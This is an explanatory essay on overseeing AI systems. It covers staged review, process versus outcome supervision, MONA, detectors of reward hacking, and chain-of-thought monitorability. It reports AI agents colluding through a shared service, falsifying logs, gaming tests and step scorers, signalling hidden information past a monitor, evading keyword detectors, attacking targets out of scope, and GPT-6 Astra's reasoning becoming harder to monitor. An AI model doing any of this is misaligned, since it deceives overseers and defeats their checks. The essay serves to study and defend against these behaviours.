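The incident is good evidence that assigning agents to separate environments isn't enough to isolate them. Each environment was closed, but a service that all the agents needed for ordinary work connected them. The incident also gives less reason to hope that bounded tasks will keep components from combining. Every agent had a limited exercise to finish, and a shared obstacle was enough to get them to work together.

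This case is much weaker evidence about designs that enforce their boundaries. The separation failed because all the agents could use a shared service, so nobody learned how they would have behaved without one. The system also wasn't an open agency. The agents were assigned to solve exercises rather than find faults in one another's work, and nearly all of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion were present. The case therefore doesn't test his argument that opposing roles would disrupt collusion.

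The hospital should look for channels between stages before the migration starts. Staff can list every service that two stages share and try to pass a message from one stage to the other. If they fail, a channel may still exist, and a capable agent with several days to look might find it. Removing a shared service altogether gives more reason for confidence than failing to pass a message through it.

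The hospital should also keep its logs where the agents can't alter them. OpenAI's agents had studied how to falsify their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A reviewer at a gate who relies on an agent's own account of its work would be vulnerable to the same kind of falsification.

The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small part of the relevant activity. The transcripts were open to inspection in principle, but no person could have read them all in the six days the investigators spent at OpenAI.

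### The cost of keeping work readable

Even if staged review works, Carlsmith thinks a developer could probably reach a given level of ability faster and more cheaply without it, by training the whole system together, letting components share a memory that people can't read, and not requiring them to reason in human terms. He calls the difference a "tax" and expects it to grow as more of the important thinking has to take place in the readable parts. At very high levels of ability, that thinking may not even be possible in concepts that people understand.

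Soares draws a harsher conclusion from a similar comparison. He expects systems without such divisions to become dangerous before people working with divided ones can prevent it. A hospital's careful migration would not protect against what a less careful developer builds elsewhere. This is an objection to relying on the open agency to protect the world, and it does little to weaken the case for using one inside the hospital.

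Drexler thinks the economic pressure runs partly the other way. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he notes that systems built from several components have become dominant, and he argues that large projects need delegation and review no matter who does the work. His evidence shows that developers find it useful to combine components, but not that they keep the exchanges between those components readable. A company could easily combine ten models that exchange data no person can follow.

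Carlsmith sees some hope in commercial demand, because customers may want systems that they can inspect and steer. He also thinks the tax may be acceptable for some jobs and not others. Even if an open agency could supply trustworthy work only occasionally and at great expense, developers could still use that work to make other systems safer. The hospital faces the same choice on a smaller scale, and might pay a pharmacist to read the allergy mapping but have a script check the mapping of room numbers.

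### When output grows faster than review

Reviewers' attention is often the scarcest resource in this arrangement. If AI agents double the amount of work to review and the hospital has the same number of reviewers, the reviewers must spend half as long on each product, let a queue build up or leave some of the reviewing to machines.

He et al. (July 2026) found that output about doubled among 802 software developers. The merge rate, which is the share of proposed changes that reviewers accept into the shared code, stayed flat. So did the revert rate, which is the share of accepted changes that someone later undoes. At first sight, reviewers seem to have handled twice the work without accepting a larger share of faulty changes.

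That may be what happened, but the rates could also look the same if review had got worse. Reviewers who read more hastily can still accept the same share of changes. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change, and a busy team may notice fewer faults or fix them with new changes instead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers propose 1,000 changes a month and 100 are faulty. Reviewers accept all the sound changes and catch 80 of the faulty ones, so they merge 920 changes, of which 20 are faulty. The team later finds and reverts 10 of those. Output then doubles to 2,000 changes, with 200 faulty, and the hurried reviewers catch only 120. They merge 1,880 changes, of which 80 are faulty, and the team finds and reverts 20.

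| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Merge rate | 92% | 94% |
| Revert rate | 1.09% | 1.06% |
| Share of faulty changes that reviewers caught | 80% | 60% |
| Undiscovered faults left in the code | 10 | 60 |

The merge and revert rates barely change, although review has become much worse and six times as many undiscovered faults remain. Even if review had stayed as good, doubling the output at the same rates would leave twice as many faults for users to run into.

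A company could check whether review quality held by having experienced reviewers re-examine, without time pressure, a random sample of changes merged before and after the increase. It would have to hide the dates so that the reviewers didn't look harder at the newer changes. It could also plant known faults among the proposals and count how many the ordinary reviewers catch. Both methods take time from people who are already overloaded, but a few hundred changes with planted faults would be enough to reveal a fall from 80% to 60% in the share caught. A random sample would have to be much larger, because most merged changes contain no faults.

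## Does supervising steps work better than supervising results?

Developers who train a model on reviewers' verdicts can reward either the finished result (outcome supervision) or the visible steps that led to it (process supervision). The research organisation Ought favoured process supervision. Most experiments that compare the two use mathematics, where a computer can mark the final answers.

### One score for the answer or one for each step

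Suppose a model solves a problem $x$ by writing a solution $y$ in $S$ steps, $y_1$ to $y_S$. Under outcome supervision, the whole solution earns a single score:

$$R_{\text{outcome}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under process supervision, each step earns a score $r$ that depends on the problem and on the earlier steps, $y_{<j}$. The simplest total is the sum:

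$$R_{\text{process}}(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{S} r(x,\,y_{<j},\,y_j)$$

Suppose a clinic has 2 boxes with 2 vials of vaccine in each, a nurse uses 1 vial, and the question is how many are left. One solution multiplies 2 by 2, then subtracts 1 to get 3. Another adds the number of boxes to the number of vials in a box, then subtracts 1, and also gets 3. Both get an outcome reward of 1, so training reinforces the bad method as much as the good one. With 3 boxes of 5 vials, the bad method gives 7 instead of 14. A grader who gives 1 point for each correct step would give the good solution 2 points and the bad one 1, or 0 if steps after a mistake don't count.

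Adding up the step scores lets a solution gain extra points for correct but useless steps, so researchers often multiply the scores together or use only the lowest one.

People can't mark every step of every solution a model writes during training, so developers train a second network to predict the marks. An outcome reward model, or outcome scorer, predicts whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward model, or step scorer, predicts whether each step is correct. Training a step scorer still takes many labelled examples. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) notes that earlier researchers had hired experts to label steps by hand, which is hard on a large scale.

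### The first experiments

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind published the first thorough comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, in 2022. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. For each problem, their model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a scorer picked one. To train a step scorer, they had people mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave them 9,856 step labels. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often the solution had at least one faulty step.

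| How the model learned | What picked the solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of people's written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right final answers | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of people's written solutions | Outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
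| Imitation of people's written solutions | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward from an outcome scorer | Outcome scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The kind of supervision had little effect on the final answers but a large effect on the reasoning. A person who checked only the answers would have rated the models in the third and fourth rows about equally, even though the one rewarded for final answers made hidden mistakes almost three times as often.

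The last row is surprising, because that model had no step labels and no human solutions to imitate apart from five worked examples in its prompt. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome scorer's predictions agreed more closely with people's marks for the steps than with the final-answer marks it had learned from. They warn that this may be peculiar to the dataset. A mistaken step in a word problem probably rarely leads to the right whole number, so the final mark is a fairly good guide to whether the steps are right. The smaller differences in the table mean little. The 12.4% is an average over raters. It would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

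OpenAI's claim that feedback on steps works significantly better comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which reports a larger experiment on MATH, a harder set of problems. Labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake, producing about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To use the labellers' time well, the researchers mainly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current step scorer, since the scorer had to be wrong about at least one step in each.

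The step scorer rated a whole solution by multiplying its ratings for the steps. Ten steps that each have a 95% chance of being right give $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. If one of the ten has only a 20% chance, the product drops to about 0.13. The step scorer's top-rated solution, out of up to 1,860 per problem, was right for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The outcome scorer did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the step scorer's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exams, the step scorer got 72.9% right, the outcome scorer 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

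The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison with small models. They trained the small scorers on identical solutions and varied only the marks, using the large step scorer in place of human labellers. Scorers trained on marks for each step did better at every amount of data than scorers trained on one mark for the whole solution, even when that mark came from the large scorer instead of a check of the final answer.

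The main limit of this evidence for an overseer is that the scorers only chose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions. If they had, the model could have learned to write solutions that the scorers overrate.

### DeepSeek's return to results

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that had learned much of its reasoning from rewards for results. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated, the first version, R1-Zero, earned rewards only for using the required format and for passing automatic checks, such as matching a known answer or running code. DeepSeek avoided learned scorers to prevent reward hacking.

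DeepSeek had tried step scorers early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, gives the company's reasons for dropping them. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard. A learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in DeepSeek's words, and developers have to keep retraining it. One company's early attempts can't establish that reward hacking is inevitable, but the success of R1 showed that a developer could get strong reasoning without scoring any steps.

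*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. A reward for right answers doesn't train a model to write steps that people can follow. To address this, DeepSeek first trained the next version on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then rewarded it for consistently using one language. In a later stage, DeepSeek used learned scorers again to make the model more helpful and less harmful, since no automatic check exists for those qualities.

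Theory gives some support to rewarding results. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from steps, as long as the data covers enough of the relevant situations. For a task of 20 steps, a polynomial factor might be $20^2$, or 400, while an exponential one such as $2^{20}$ would be about a million. Collecting 400 times as much data can still be expensive. But the theorem suggests that if supervising steps works better in practice, the cause is probably weak algorithms and not a basic lack of information in the results.

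This is consistent with Emadi's formula, in which the number of marks needed to find a faulty step grows exponentially with the step's distance from the end. If later steps hide nearly all the effects of a fault, it hardly lowers the final score, so a model can learn to score well without anyone finding the fault. An overseer who cares about the fault for another reason still needs a closer check.

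Jia and colleagues also prove that developers can derive an ideal step score from outcomes, if they can run the model onward from any point in a solution. The score is the advantage function:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the expected final reward from situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking step $a$ there. If the model reaches the right answer 40% of the time from the situation before a step and 70% of the time from the situation after it, the step scores the difference, 0.3. This score requires no human labels, but it measures only how much a step helps to obtain the reward. In the clinic problem, adding 2 boxes to 2 vials leads to the right answer as reliably as multiplying them, so the wrong step would score as high as the right one.

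### Combining step checks with results

Developers can also reward both. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, mixed the two rewards in a weighted average:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{out}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{pv}}$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a right answer, and $R_{\text{pv}}$ is the share of steps that a program verified as correct. The researchers also tried a strict version in which a right answer received no reward unless every step was correct. On arithmetic problems longer than any in training, adding step checks raised the success rate by 4–5%, and a mix with 80% of the weight on the steps gave the best balance. The researchers had generated the problems, so a program could check every step exactly. Their test also counted a solution as correct only if all its steps were, which favours a model rewarded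 for its steps. The experiment is good evidence that step checks help when they are exact, though only for very small models on artificial problems.

On real problems, the steps can seldom be checked exactly. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) relies on the answer check when some solutions pass and others fail, and uses a learned step scorer only when every solution fails. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and each earns credit according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If they all fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the reward. If each solution has a 2% chance of success, a group of eight will all fail about 85% of the time ($0.98^8$).

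This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a 500-problem version of MATH from 39.8% to 41.6%. Replacing the answer check with the product of the step scores cut it to 14.2%. The three methods differed far less for a 7-billion-parameter model, at 61.7%, 62.3% and 61.0%. The larger model's most striking gain, from 6.7% to 10% on a 30-problem competition, came from solving one more problem. The results therefore support keeping the answer check as the main criterion more strongly than adding the step scorer.

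### How a model games a step scorer

A step scorer is itself an opaque network, trained on a limited set of labelled solutions. It may rate steps highly for features that usually accompany good steps, such as numbered headings or a confident restatement of the question. When another model trains on these ratings, any wording that raises them becomes more common, whether or not it improves the mathematics. With more training, the model can exploit more of the scorer's mistakes.

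Agrawal and colleagues used problems that were still too hard for the model after a round of training. When they rewarded only the product of the step scores, the scores rose quickly but the share of right answers barely changed. In one example, the model received a high score for a long, neatly numbered solution to a geometry problem, although the reasoning contained a basic error.

They then had a second step scorer, which had played no part in the training, rate the same kind of work:

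| | Training scorer's average | Second scorer's average | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the product of step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| Trained with VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The large gap between the two scorers' results in the first row suggests that the model had learned one scorer's peculiarities. An overseer who saw only the 0.51 score would have judged it the better model. VeriGate reduces this effect by comparing solutions to the same problem, so a trick that raises every score equally isn't rewarded, but a trick that works in only some of the solutions can still be rewarded.

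*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) suggests replacing the learned scorer with a program that checks each step against a declared rule for the kind of output that step must produce. This removes the learned judge whose habits training could exploit. But such a rule may cover much less than a person would want. In the clinic problem, a rule that the first step must produce a whole number would accept the addition as well as the multiplication.

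### Training on one step at a time

Even with better step scores, a model may use one step to make a later one easier to pass. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking. It requires at least two steps that earn the unintended reward together but not separately. The researchers wanted to prevent it even when the overseer can't recognise it.

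In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises its own reward plus all the rewards expected to follow:

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

$T$ is the last step, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Because later rewards count towards an earlier action, training can teach the AI a plan whose purpose nobody else understands. Giving a separate reward for each step doesn't change this, since every action still gets credit for the rewards that follow it.

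MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, drops the sum over the future:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

$r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The model can therefore still learn to prepare for later steps, as long as the overseer can see why the preparation makes sense.

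Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and an overseer checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough. Easy tests and thorough tests both earn an approval of 0.9. The program is later rewarded for passing the tests, and it earns 1.0 if they are easy and 0.5 if they are thorough. Ordinary training without a discount adds the two rewards, which gives 1.9 for easy tests and 1.4 for thorough ones, so it pushes the model towards easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the approval alone, which is 0.9 in both cases, so it doesn't push the model towards easy tests, even though the overseer never noticed that they were too easy.

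Farquhar and colleagues state the general point in terms of control incentives. A model has an incentive to control something if it could get more reward by setting it directly. When an ordinary model acts, its training gives it an incentive to control every later situation and reward. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval it receives, so it could still learn to mislead the person who grants that approval.

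### The three MONA experiments

The tests-then-program task was one of three experiments. The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and used another model to judge whether its tests were valid and correct. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct tests that all expected the same output, which made them trivial to pass. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. The setting is somewhat artificial because Gemini already programmed well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

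In the second experiment, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model never named a nationality but signalled it through the tone of the rewritten text. For two applications that differed only in whether the applicant was Welsh or English, it described the English applicant's finances more doubtfully. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's score fell sharply. The score of the model trained with MONA didn't, and that model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

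The monitor didn't cause the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet it still hid the information. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to pass itself a hidden message because doing so earns it more reward, but it is weak evidence that monitors cause models to hide information.

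The third experiment used a grid on which an agent could push two boxes into a hole. It was supposed to push in only one, after which a camera would detect the box and end the task. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view with one box and collected the reward twice, but an agent with MONA's one-step horizon did not.

In the two language-model experiments, the ordinary and MONA versions received the same rewards for each step. Their behaviour differed because only the ordinary version let rewards from a later step reinforce an earlier one. This is probably the most useful result for someone designing process supervision, because it shows that scoring each step isn't enough. However, both tasks had only two steps, and the longer experiment used a toy task without a language model.

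### Approval must not depend on results

Farquhar and colleagues then tried a plausible way to automate approval in the loan task. A frozen model completed each task from the rewritten application, and the quality of its decision determined the approval. The hidden use of nationality returned because rewritten applications whose tone revealed nationality led the frozen model to better-scoring decisions.

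So the overseer has to base approval on whether the step looks like a good idea, before anyone sees what it leads to. In what they consider the safest version, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. This is restrictive, and they expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be to the model as it continues the task. At the other extreme, if the overseer plays out the task and calculates approval from the final reward, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

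The advantage function is an ideal step score if the final reward measures what people want, but if the reward can be exploited, the function also gives high scores to steps that lead to the exploit. MONA instead needs someone to approve each step on its merits, as a pharmacist in the hospital migration might do for a line of the mapping.

### What MONA costs and leaves unsolved

A model trained with MONA won't learn a strategy, harmful or good, just because it succeeds in ways the overseer can't foresee. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In Go, giving up such moves would bring no benefit, since the rules define winning exactly. MONA makes more sense when people doubt both their measure of success and their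 ability to notice when that measure is wrong.

Agrawal and colleagues provide indirect evidence that MONA's approach may reduce accuracy. VeriGate credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, the kind of backward credit that MONA removes. Without the later scores, the small model's accuracy on the MATH problems fell from 41.6% to 38.4%, slightly below its accuracy when trained on answers alone. This wasn't a test of MONA, because the step scores weren't designed to judge a step's future usefulness.

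Developers can combine supervising steps with supervising results by counting the rewards of the next few steps and relying on approval for the rest. In the grid experiment, counting more steps made the agent better at the task when the approval was unreliable, but past a certain number it started blocking the camera. Even when the approval was quite noisy, the agent did the job properly with some number of steps counted.

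MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test input and prints the expected output. A chatbot that agrees with a user's mistaken belief to please them also needs only one step. The developer therefore has to make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, but a very capable system might do serious damage in a step that looks small. MONA stops this part of the training from rewarding planning ahead, but a model might still plan ahead for reasons it acquired elsewhere in training.

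In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. They advised better monitoring first, but warned about training against the monitor. An agent penalised when a scanner catches it sending malicious code might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Since agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, developers have more reason to ask which of their training tasks could use MONA.

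### Detecting attempts as well as successes

Developers must also choose between conduct and results when they teach a monitor what to look for. A programming agent can pass its tests by fixing the program or by deleting the test that exposes the bug. If it deletes one test and another still fails, it has tried to cheat without success. A developer who counts only successful exploits as cheating will label that attempt as honest work.

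In October 2026, Jiang, Li and colleagues measured the effect of this choice in *HACKTRACE*. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempt programming problems with up to three rounds of revision, and collected 173,561 records. A stronger model judged whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as altered tests or copied answers. The researchers then trained detectors on two sets of labels. One set marked every shortcut, and the other marked only successful exploits, meaning shortcuts in programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set.

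Their measure was again AUROC, on which guessing gives 0.5, and they compared shortcuts with honest work on the same problem. On tasks where the agent could edit the tests, the detectors that read the model's internal activations gave these results:

| Detectors trained on | Score at finding successful exploits | Score at finding all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Successful exploits | 0.882–0.987 | 0.133–0.650 |
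| The behaviour itself | 0.721–0.819 | 0.962–0.998 |

A score of 0.133 is much worse than guessing. Most of this comes from the labels. Only 294 of the 11,003 attempts in the training data for these tasks were successful exploits, so the detectors learned to treat about 97% of the attempts as good conduct. Detectors that read only the code made the same mistake. The gap was much smaller when the agent could not edit the tests, because most shortcuts then succeeded and the two sets of labels largely agreed. The figures for finding successful exploits are less certain, since 80% of the successes in the test set came from three problems.

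Jiang and colleagues also used their detector in training. The agent earned

$$R - \lambda\psi$$

where $R$ is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 if they fail, $\psi$ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, 82–91% of the passing solutions were cheating. With $\lambda$ at 2 or 10, this fell to 1–5%, and the share of all attempts that passed honestly rose from 5–8% to 27–32%. Only about half of those honest passes also passed the hidden tests, so the penalty made the agent much more honest without making it a reliable programmer.

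With $\lambda$ at 0.5, 81% of the passes still came from cheating. An agent caught cheating with complete certainty earned $1-0.5=0.5$, while one that tried honestly and failed earned nothing. Accurate detection doesn't discourage cheating if getting caught still earns more than failing honestly.

The choice of detector also mattered. When the penalty came from a simple detector based on the words in the files, the agent learned to write shortcuts with hardly any comments. After 240 training steps, that detector missed 339 of 344 shortcuts, and cheating was back to 46% of the passing solutions. A detector based on activations, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. Penalties based on activations held up for the 120 to 360 steps tested, but that is too few to show that a model can't learn to evade them.

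The cheating rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers had told the agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary". When they told it only that it couldn't edit the tests, without suggesting a shortcut, it cheated about 1% of the time. The lesson about labels should apply better to ordinary use, because it doesn't depend on how often an agent cheats. For example, a company that wants to catch its file agent deleting things without permission should also record the attempts that a locked folder stopped.

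## Can reviewers rely on the reasoning a model writes down?

Developers often have a monitor read a model's chain of thought to look for attempts to cheat. This text lies between the model's output and its internal computation. How much a reviewer can learn from it depends largely on whether the model needed to write it.

### When a model has to think in writing

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each about the length of a short word. It produces each token by passing the text so far through its layers once, which allows only a limited number of steps of computation in a row. The new token then becomes part of the text for the next pass, so writing lets a model carry out a longer calculation than it could in one pass. Similarly, most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper for 4,817 times 3,926.

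If a task is hard enough, the model has to write its intermediate results in the text in some form, so a reviewer has a chance of finding them. On an easy task, the text may play no part in producing the answer. The model could settle on an answer in the first pass and then write a fluent argument for it, and a reviewer couldn't tell from the argument that the answer came first.

The same applies to misconduct. An agent needs little thought to delete an inconvenient test, but it probably needs a lot to plan an attack on a well-defended network. So the chain of thought should reveal more about misconduct that takes long planning than about simple misconduct.

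### Faithful and monitorable

Researchers assess whether written reasoning is faithful and whether it is monitorable. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines reasoning as faithful if the written steps correspond to the reasoning mechanisms the model used. Reasoning is monitorable if a reviewer can use it to predict or catch the behaviour they care about.

Suppose a programming agent makes a test pass by typing in the expected answer. If it writes "Change the function, then run the tests", every word may be true, but a reviewer learns nothing about the cheating. If it writes "I'll type in the expected value because time is short", the reviewer can catch the cheating, even if the explanation is partly unfaithful because time had nothing to do with the decision. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of faithfulness in reasoning models, cites earlier research which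 found that models could appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they left out key factors. How easy they were to monitor also varied sharply between model families.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) split monitorability into legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). They wrote instructions that let any capable language model score both, and checked the scores on reasoning they had deliberately damaged. The leading models of October 2025 scored high on both measures when working on difficult benchmarks.

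These scores are easy to collect, so a developer can track them across model versions. But a complete, well-written rationalisation would also score well on both, because an argument can lead a person to the answer without being the reasoning the model used. Emmons and colleagues say their method measures how models reason by default and complements stress tests on models that try to evade a monitor.

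### Planting a hint

To test faithfulness, researchers need to know something about what drove the answer, so they usually introduce an influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. If 40 answers out of 100 switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of those cases, the model has acknowledged the hint in 30% of the switches. Researchers also have to allow for answers that would have changed by chance.

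According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then rationalise it in the chain of thought. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave hints to newer reasoning models and found that models which used a hint usually did not mention it in their reasoning.

Training a model to reason at length seems to help, but unevenly. *Lie to Me* describes a test that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models without such training, though the test used only hints about the user's opinion. Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek's R1, which acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An overseer therefore can't assume that a rate measured with one kind of hint holds for another.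 The low figure may be more relevant to cheating, since a leaked answer key helps the model that finds it.

Other researchers edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after half the reasoning is removed, the model didn't need that half to reach it. The models often still reached the right answer after such changes. This fits the distinction between easy and hard tasks, since the models didn't need the original text for those questions, though it may have been true.

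Reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looks for contradictions on standard benchmarks. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when asked the reverse, and support each answer with a different argument. At least one of those arguments can't be what produced the yes. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

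All these tests infer the cause from changes in what the model writes. Parcalabescu and Frank, cited in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, object that the tests therefore measure whether outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. The objection seems right, and it means that a good score on a faithfulness test is as hard to extend to untested cases as any other output-based result.

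### Monitors that read the reasoning

An overseer who mainly wants to catch misconduct doesn't need a model's written reasoning to be fully faithful. In March 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to watch another for reward hacking on programming tasks. The monitor caught more reward hacking when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the programming model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A later agent similarly stopped describing its shortcuts in comments when a detector penalised the words. The resulting advice was to read the reasoning but not to use its content in training.

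A later OpenAI suite by Guan and colleagues (2025) measures monitorability more broadly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its three types of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the task has few possible solutions, such as a problem that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
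- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something that researchers can measure separately, such as whether the code contains a reward hack.

The score combines the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases that the monitor flags, with the true negative rate (TNR), the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. It is the square of their geometric mean, which is just their product:

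$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. One that catches 80% of the real cases and raises false alarms on 10% of the others scores $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$.

On this suite, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and monitors generally did better when the chain of thought was longer. Actions alone are often enough to expose highly destructive behavior. They are less informative about whether bad work was deliberate, because a model that underperforms on purpose in a safety experiment may leave the same record as one that lacks the ability to do better.

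Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, also in the system card, show how written reasoning can help reviewers interpret a model's actions. The institute gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulation where the internet seemed to be open by accident, and Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. A reviewer who saw only the actions might have attributed an attack to a misunderstanding, but in a subset of runs chosen because such attacks were more likely, Astra's reasoning always included discussion of what was in scope. However, it also often included discussion of whether the environment was a simulation, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

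### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its most capable widely available model. In OpenAI's own tests, it was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models. It scored lower on monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on average when the monitor saw only the reasoning, and generally when the monitor saw everything. It scored higher when the monitor saw only actions and final answers, partly because its answers mentioned the hint more often.

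Most of the decline comes from shorter reasoning. Astra often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and sometimes writes little or nothing before it acts. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments but remained in two others. In those two, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them with reasoning that looked independent of the change. Hint experiments test for this same failure. On impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly described it as getting around the rule. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

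Astra also needs written reasoning less than Sol does. The AI Security Institute measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems each model can solve half the time without writing any reasoning, and expressed that difficulty as a length of time. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. If the difference is even roughly right, the model can do a growing range of tasks without writing down intermediate results for a reviewer to read.

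A further measure is controllability, a model's ability to shape its reasoning on request. The test pairs a question with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. Low scores are reassuring, since a model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning either. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, OpenAI reports these results:

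| Model | Share of instructions about its reasoning that it followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one case, the models were instructed to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. GPT-6 Sol, which appeared later in September, kept reasoning about the question, so the newest models don't all have as much control as Astra.

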